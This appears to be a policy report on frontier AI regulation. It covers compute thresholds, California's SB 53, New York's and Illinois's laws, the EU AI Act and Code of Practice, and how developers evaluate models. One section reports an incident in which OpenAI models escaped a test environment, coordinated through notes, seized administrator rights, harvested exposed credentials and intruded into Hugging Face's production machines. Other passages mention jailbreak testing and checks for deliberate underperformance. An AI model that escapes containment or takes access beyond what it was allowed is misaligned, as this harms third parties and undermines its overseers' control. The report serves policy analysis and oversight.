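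Developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell exactly which forecast was right. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that observers expected tens of models to exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months, which fits the forecasts. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore several dozen models above 10^25 FLOP and perhaps two dozen above 10^26.

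There are far fewer covered companies than covered models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI. It also states that no current model reaches 10^26 FLOP, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Epoch AI's estimate for that model is one of its more precise, so Brookings's count of companies is more useful than its claim about models.

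The EU's lower threshold covers firms that California's does not. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral trained its Large 2 model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. This helps explain why France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold itself, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

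Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the industry. If a law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the total above a fixed 10^26 would reach 81. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a stable number. But a new model could fall outside the law because another company had trained a much larger one, even if the new model was as dangerous as those the law covered a year before. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs.

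### The case against counting computation

Critics of compute thresholds worry more about which models the thresholds miss than how many they cover, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training compute. For example, when Epoch AI checked its method of estimating compute from test scores, it estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 had used 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The model performed as though it had been trained with more than four times as much compute. If efficiency keeps improving that much, dangerous models will eventually fall below a fixed threshold.

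Competitors also catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyberattack skills in October 2026, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. So after one company's model gains a dangerous ability, a developer that the company's regulator has no power over may soon release a model with the same ability. The comparison does not show how much computing GLM-5.3 needed.

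Another objection is that the EU's threshold and Biden's 10^26 both ignore the computing a model uses when it runs. A model becomes more capable in ordinary use when it can reason for longer, or when it is given the extra attempts and tools that testers use for elicitation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference at run time, though these numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Ansari also cites earlier work on other ways to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding an existing one.

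Defenders reply that a threshold only selects models for closer review. They argue that training compute doesn't have to measure danger precisely, as long as it reliably separates a few dozen leading models from thousands of others at little cost. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to replace the metric itself if it stops working. Ansari also concludes that thresholds remain useful for a first screening, despite the criticisms.

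This reply is persuasive for models that the law covers unnecessarily. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer runs some tests, reports that it found nothing and spends a modest amount of money. The reply works less well for a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model never gets a closer evaluation. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly closes this gap, but officials can use it only if they learn about the model some other way. A compute threshold is therefore much better at sparing small companies than at finding every dangerous model, and legislators who rely on one also need a way to cover the dangerous models it misses.

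### Regulating companies in place of models

A law could instead define which companies it covers and apply its duties to everything they build. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test. The FRONTIER Act would add a test based on research and development spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that this would focus the law on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

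Spending is a better guide than revenue for a start-up that trains an enormous model before it has anything to sell. Both are easier to verify than a model's abilities because large companies already keep audited accounts, although a firm with many other businesses could dispute which of its research counts as AI. Under a company-wide rule, regulators also don't have to decide whether two versions of a system count as separate models. The rule could still miss a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

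The stronger reason for looking at companies is that some dangers arise before a product exists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security and internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. They published the paper in January, six months before an incident that supported their argument.

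### When the duty begins

A law can attach duties to the start of training, to the first internal use, to public release or to later changes. Belfield favours an early start. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Regulators might eventually approve each run in advance, which would amount to licensing. An early duty gives officials time to act, but they would be judging a forecast because there is no finished model to test. The EU asks for much less at this stage. It requires a notice, which can be due before training ends if the developer already knows that the model will cross the threshold.

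Internal deployment comes next, and SB 1047's testing duty would have applied from this point. This stage is harder to define because developers let unfinished models use tools and run programs during training, so a model may be acting on real computers well before anyone would say the company had deployed it.

Public release is the easiest date to verify, because everyone can see it. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, according to ZwillGen. Someone has to decide which changes are substantial. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Commerce official 180 days to write criteria. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. That is sensible for counting training runs, but it would be a poor rule for safety tests if the further training added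 new abilities.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main source for what followed is OpenAI's August technical report.

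The trouble began in training on 8 May, when a model that could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried unsuccessfully to get online by attacking Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. Over the following days, models in other runs began leaving notes for one another on the service, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. On 26 June, models in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on that decision.

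OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after it crashed, and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. On 8 July, models found another way out. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, apparently to find material that would help them solve their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July.

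Two models took part in the intrusion, and neither was awaiting release. An internal research prototype, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of it. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used it for research, and the company did not intend to release it. OpenAI was still working on it, since the company reports stopping all training and use of the model on 25 July. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which was already on sale, though the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards. This description comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in separating the incident from its products, but the company also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

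A testing duty that began at public release would never have applied to the prototype, which was never going to be released, and Sol had already been released. A compute threshold might well have covered the prototype, given its size, but only under a law whose duties began before release. On this evidence, a mandate that starts at release comes too late for some of the risks it is meant to address. The damage was far below California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but the models had gained control of another company's computers without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

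Requiring a safety evaluation earlier would not have been enough, because the prototype did its damage during one, and an earlier evaluation could have led to the same break-in sooner. OpenAI needed a more secure test environment and a rule for stopping a run after a serious warning. It acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the bill. A containment duty would have had to apply by 8 May to help here, because that is when a model in training first attacked the service that connected it to other machines.

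## What a developer must do before release under the laws in force

An American company that sells its largest models in Europe must comply with two laws in December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages between then and January 2028. The four laws require similar paperwork, but only the AI Act directly requires testing. The state laws require a company to publish its method for assessing dangers, follow that method and summarise the results.

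### California's framework and the duty to follow it

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which are above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. Their first task is to write a safety framework and publish it on their website. The statute, which ETO AGORA reproduces in full, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, and several of them concern evaluation. The developer must describe how it:

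- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- applies safeguards in response to those assessments
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company

The remaining subjects include the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

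SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and must then comply with that framework, so skipping a test it promised there breaks the law. The law doesn't explicitly require a developer to test a model before release, and it doesn't specify a benchmark, a passing score or how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities.

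The strength of the duty therefore depends on what each company chooses to promise. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert testing for biological weapons risks and carries out 150, while another promises "appropriate testing" and carries out 20. The first has violated its framework, and the second probably has not. A cautious lawyer would advise vague promises, which would make the published framework less useful to readers.

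A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it whenever it likes. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so it could in principle drop a test, release a model and announce the change afterwards. In the meantime, SB 53 would still prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

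### What California requires at release and afterwards

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If no third party tested the model, the developer can comply by reporting that.

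A system card that contains all this information is enough. The company can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the type of material removed and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to send the report to any official in advance and can publish it when the model goes on sale. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch", which is a fair description of these rules.

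Internal use does not trigger a public report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but late amendments moved them to a confidential channel, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This is the routine filing most likely to have covered the unreleased OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, if the prototype was above the compute threshold.

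When something goes wrong, a developer has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
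- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These conditions exclude many events that a regulator would want to know about. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. No injuries were reported in the Hugging Face break-in, so the deception category is probably the only one that could have applied to it. The public will learn little about the incidents developers do report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and, from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with the companies'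 names removed.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This matters for evaluations because the staff who run the tests are best placed to notice when a published summary leaves out a bad result. However, legislators removed contractors from the protection late in the process.

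Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the same analysis for the California Legislature. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A single fine would cost less than the hypothetical $15 million annual evaluation budget in the earlier example. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

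### New York's additions

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as versions of the same template. The laws share the threshold of 10^26 operations, the $500 million revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk, so a compliance officer can reuse most of a California filing in the other two states.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, as SB 1047 would have done. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced much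 of the bill with text from California's law, including its definition of covered models.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's SB 53 in several ways. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. This gives New York's Attorney General a better argument against a framework that promises only "appropriate testing". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

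New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it, funded by a fee on large developers. The office can write rules and consider requiring more information from companies, such as details of what happened after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53. New York could therefore make its reporting duties considerably heavier without passing another law, but the act does not authorise the office to prescribe tests.

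A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act has no procedure for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a licensing system. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file, but for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue, the main burden is the paperwork.

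### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, regards it as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of state laws. The Illinois law adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party, a requirement that legislators had removed from SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year and publish a framework, starting on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days to begin. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must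 publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers compliance with the framework and disclosure rules. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but has no duty to assess whether those tests were any good. An audit would still reveal that a developer had skipped a test without saying so, which is difficult to detect from a system card alone.

Illinois's law resembles New York's in several other ways. From 1 January 2027, large developers need a disclosure statement. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and penalties are capped at the same $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also has whistleblower protections like California's, and it requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

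The act gives no separate starting date for the transparency report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm published before the governor signed the bill, gives the date as January 2028. That date makes sense for at least the risk summaries, which describe assessments made under a framework that isn't due until then. The uncertainty should matter little to a company that already publishes the same information in California.

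### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft. A company that ran no tests would not meet the wording or the purpose of the article, even if it published an honest statement saying so.

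The article sets no deadline for testing. But in the European Commission's published text, Recital 114 calls for evaluations through internal or independent external testing, particularly before a model is first placed on the market. A recital explains the purpose of a European law and helps judges interpret it, but creates no separate duty.

Article 55 also leaves open which tests a company should run. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, developers can rely on the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing is optional, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but a company that refuses must show the Commission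 that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Like the state laws, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) starts with a safety framework. Signatories must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets access to the unredacted version within five business days. The framework must define risk levels, state which levels the company considers acceptable and describe the safeguards needed at each. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. This forecast gives the AI Office advance warning that no state law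 provides.

During development, signatories run lighter evaluations, often automated, at points that they choose in advance. These could be a certain amount of training compute or the first time more users get access. Before release they must complete a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
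2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under the framework.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and assess the model again.

Developers still choose the tests, but the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art and suited to the risk, along with some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its examples include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. In the example of the two developers, the company that promised only "appropriate testing" and did 20 hours could not rely on its own wording in Europe, because the AI Office could compare those 20 hours with what the best developers do.

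The results go into a Model Report, which signatories must send to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, describes the report as covering the model's characteristics, the risk assessment and the safeguards. Under the Code, signatories decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable, so the report is not a request for permission. It does give officials a chance to object before the model is released. California's developers publish their reports at the time of release, so officials there don't get that chance.

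### Outside testers under the Code

California requires developers only to report how far outsiders took part in an evaluation. The Code generally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, judged by benchmark results and features such as architecture. Usually only a company that built both models has enough information to compare them, so the second exemption is most useful to established developers that release frequent updates. A newcomer will normally have to pay for an outside evaluation.

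Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. These evaluators can examine the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning the model writes out before answering. They need the version with the fewest safeguards because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it.

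Under the Code, a signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on security, user data and responsible disclosure. The signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, and it may not train its models on the test material without permission. This last rule keeps the tests useful, since a model trained on the questions can score well without being any safer.

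### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

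The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice. If dialogue is not enough, the Commission has stronger powers, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. How heavy the European regime is in practice will depend on how often the Commission uses them.

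Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026, officials can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. They can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. They can appoint independent experts to do the testing and require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

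In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that appears to show a breach of the AI Act. The EU does not require approval before release, but unlike the three states, it has given its regulator an explicit power to stop a release.

### One model from training to release

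For example, Larkfield, an imaginary company based in California, had $4 billion in revenue in 2025 and has signed the EU Code. On 1 June 2026 it approves and begins a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its first above either threshold. Starting the run makes it a large frontier developer under SB 53, which has no grace period for newcomers, so Larkfield publishes its Californian framework that day. It also now knows that the model will cross the EU's threshold, so it notifies the Commission on 15 June, the last day allowed.

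Larkfield has until 13 July to confirm its European framework and until 20 July to give the AI Office the unredacted version. It can use one document for both Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of such a document, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. If adapting the framework for Europe changes it materially, Larkfield must publish the new version and its reasons for the changes in California within 30 days.

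During the summer, Larkfield runs automated evaluations at the points set in its framework. On 1 September its engineers begin using an unfinished version of the model for their own work. Larkfield does not have to announce this publicly, but it has arranged to report to the Office of Emergency Services at the end of each quarter. On 30 September it sends the office a confidential summary of its assessment of the risks from internal use.

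In October Larkfield carries out the full risk assessment. It has no earlier covered model for comparison, so it hires outside evaluators. By 13 November it has sent its Model Report to the AI Office and completed the technical documentation that the Code requires. It must keep this documentation for ten years, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act overview. Larkfield releases the model on 16 November. The same morning it publishes a system card, which serves as its transparency report in California. Neither California nor the EU has to approve the release.

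On 23 November Larkfield learns that a customer's AI agent, running on the new model, has seriously disrupted a regional power grid. The Code gives Larkfield two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so it must notify the AI Office by 25 November. The disruption injured nobody and caused $40 million in damage, so it probably isn't a critical safety incident that Larkfield must report in California. If Larkfield had lost control of the model and someone had died, its California report would have been due by 8 December.

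Larkfield sends its next summary on internal use on 31 December. From 1 January, it also needs disclosure statements in New York and Illinois to keep operating the model there. It must review its Californian framework by June 2027 and complete the Code's yearly assessment of its European framework by 16 November 2027. The European assessment is due sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on that framework, as the power grid disruption might well do.

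### The duties by law

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, including the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Testing | As promised in the framework | As promised in the framework | As promised in the framework | Required, using state-of-the-art methods |
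| Safety framework | Published | Published, in detail | Published | Sent to the AI Office |
| Report on each model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release; risk summaries machine-readable | Sent to the AI Office before release |
| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses their part | Developer discloses their part | Developer discloses their part | Required, with exemptions |
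| Compliance audit | None | None | Every year | None required by Article 55 |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Part of the continuous risk assessment |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay; 2 days for critical infrastructure |
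| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

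## How the evaluations are carried out

The four laws leave most of the method to developers, so developers' published documents show most clearly how an evaluation works. Their procedures differ in detail but follow much the same order. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers how an attack might happen, tests of the model, outside testing, whether the model deliberately underperformed, and finally the conclusion.

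### One evaluation from start to finish

Larkfield, the imaginary company from the earlier timeline, carried out its full risk assessment in October. Its cyber evaluation, described here with invented numbers, shows how the steps fit together.

The evaluators start with a *threat model*, a description of how harm could come about. In theirs, a criminal gang with one competent hacker wants to lock a hospital's computers for ransom. The gang would have to get into the network, take over an employee's account, gain administrator rights, find the patient records and lock them. For each step, the evaluators ask whether the gang could manage it alone, because the AI model adds most to the danger at the steps the gang could not manage without it.

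Next they choose tasks that represent those steps. Larkfield can't attack a real hospital, so its staff build a *cyber range*, a closed network of machines with planted security flaws, and split the attack into 20 steps that a program can check. They also turn the hardest steps into separate short tasks, so that a model that gets stuck on the third step can still be tested on the fifteenth. Nobody watches the range for intruders, so it is easier to attack than most real targets.

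Before running any tests, the evaluators write down what result they will treat as serious. Larkfield sets its *capability threshold* at completing all 20 steps without human help in at least one of 20 attempts. It also sets a warning level at 15 steps, where it will start to prepare stronger safeguards. Setting these numbers in advance stops anyone from raising them after seeing an inconvenient score.

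The next stage is elicitation, in which the evaluators try to get the model's best performance. The ordinary version refuses to attack anything, so they switch to one that the company has trained not to refuse. With a plain request and 2 million tokens per attempt, this version completes six steps on average. When the evaluators give it a hacker's usual software, a way to keep notes and 50 million tokens, its best attempt reaches step 16. They compare step 16 with the threshold because a determined gang would make the same improvements.

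The number of attempts also matters, because a gang that can retry after each failure could use a model that rarely succeeds. If a model completes the attack 5% of the time, 20 attempts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one success. Larkfield would need about 60 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

A score of 16 steps means little without a comparison. Larkfield's previous model reached 11 with the same tools and budget, and a professional security tester finished the range in two days. The most useful comparison would be to test someone with the gang's level of skill, first with ordinary software and web search and then with the model. The difference between the two results would measure how much the release adds to the danger.

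Because the model exceeded the warning level, Larkfield also tests the safeguards on the version it plans to sell. Ten specialists spend a week trying to get it to help with the same tasks. One succeeds by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, so the engineers add a filter that checks whole conversations. The specialists then try again.

Finally, the evaluators conclude in writing that the model is below the capability threshold and that the safeguards are adequate for a model above the warning level. They add that the result is hard to apply to well-guarded networks, because nobody was defending the range. Larkfield's managers then decide whether to release the model.

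### Cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, has a range of this kind with 32 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in the best of its 10 attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis of the results. The best attempt indicates how far a patient attacker might get. The average number of steps completed indicates how reliably a model works. A later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was slightly ahead of the trend on that average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost tied with it.

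Scores on the range vary considerably with the number of tokens a model may use, so UK AISI plots scores against that number. This comparison is incomplete because some models cost much less per token than others. If two models score the same with 50 million tokens, a criminal with $1,000 to spend could still get much further with the cheaper one.

OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them. It must be able to do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A benchmark score can't determine what counts as "many" or "well-protected", so people have to judge whether a model meets the definition.

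OpenAI reached its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in two stages. After a few days of internal tests, and with the help of expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. This standard is cautious because the company has to prepare for the danger until it has evidence against it. It suits tests that are much better at revealing an ability than at proving its absence. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI was no longer in doubt, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

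Astra's release then depended on its safeguards. OpenAI had said beforehand that at first only a group of testers would be able to use the model for the most advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers two kinds of test with *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. One uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, and the other spreads the attempt over a conversation.

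### Biology tests

Evaluators can run a randomised trial to find out whether a model helps novices. This is one form of the human uplift study that the EU Code lists. The evaluators recruit people with little laboratory experience, give half of them the model and the other half only web search, and set both groups the same harmless task. Graders then score the results without knowing which group each person was in.

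Such trials need many participants. Suppose 4 of 20 participants succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference or helped enormously.

Some of the newest biology tests focus more on experts than on novices. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the same arrangement. A capability result therefore applies to both products, but each needs its own safeguard test.

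The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and one about rare-earth elements. Each had 16 participants. They worked with the model and submitted reports, which graders scored on feasibility and other qualities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- A team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report.
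- No report to date, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.
- In the phage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.

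Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at helping with literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, the second biology threshold in its framework.

The low feasibility scores support that decision more strongly than the time estimates do. Graders guessed one of the time estimates, and the other rests on the opinions of participants who had just used the model. A control group working without the model would have made the comparison much more reliable, but it would also have taken up many more experts' time.

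Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the threshold but asks what higher number would have put it above. Outsiders can see that 15 working days is more than 8.4, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion at 30 days or at a feasibility score of 5. Without a stated cutoff, they can check the measurements but not how Anthropic reached its decision from them.

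OpenAI separates these two kinds of evidence more clearly. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides the biology tests into those for the High threshold, those for the more severe Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity.

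*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) identifies several new tests. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The model could not have memorised unpublished results, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could change the score noticeably.

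Another test, by Sequitur Research, simulated a laboratory project that would take several weeks in real life and measured how much of it GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The model had to design an experiment on harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet set a threshold for a concerning result. The test is useful as a baseline for later models, but its result could not have counted against this release under any rule set in advance.

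OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without its usual restrictions. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and found that the model struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. This is reassuring about beginners but weaker evidence about skilled users, who would give the model more direction.

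### Tests of automated AI research

Developers also test whether a model could automate AI research. If it could, a company might build more dangerous models faster than its evaluators could examine them. The tests use ordinary research work, so they involve no hazardous material, but only long, difficult tasks challenge current models.

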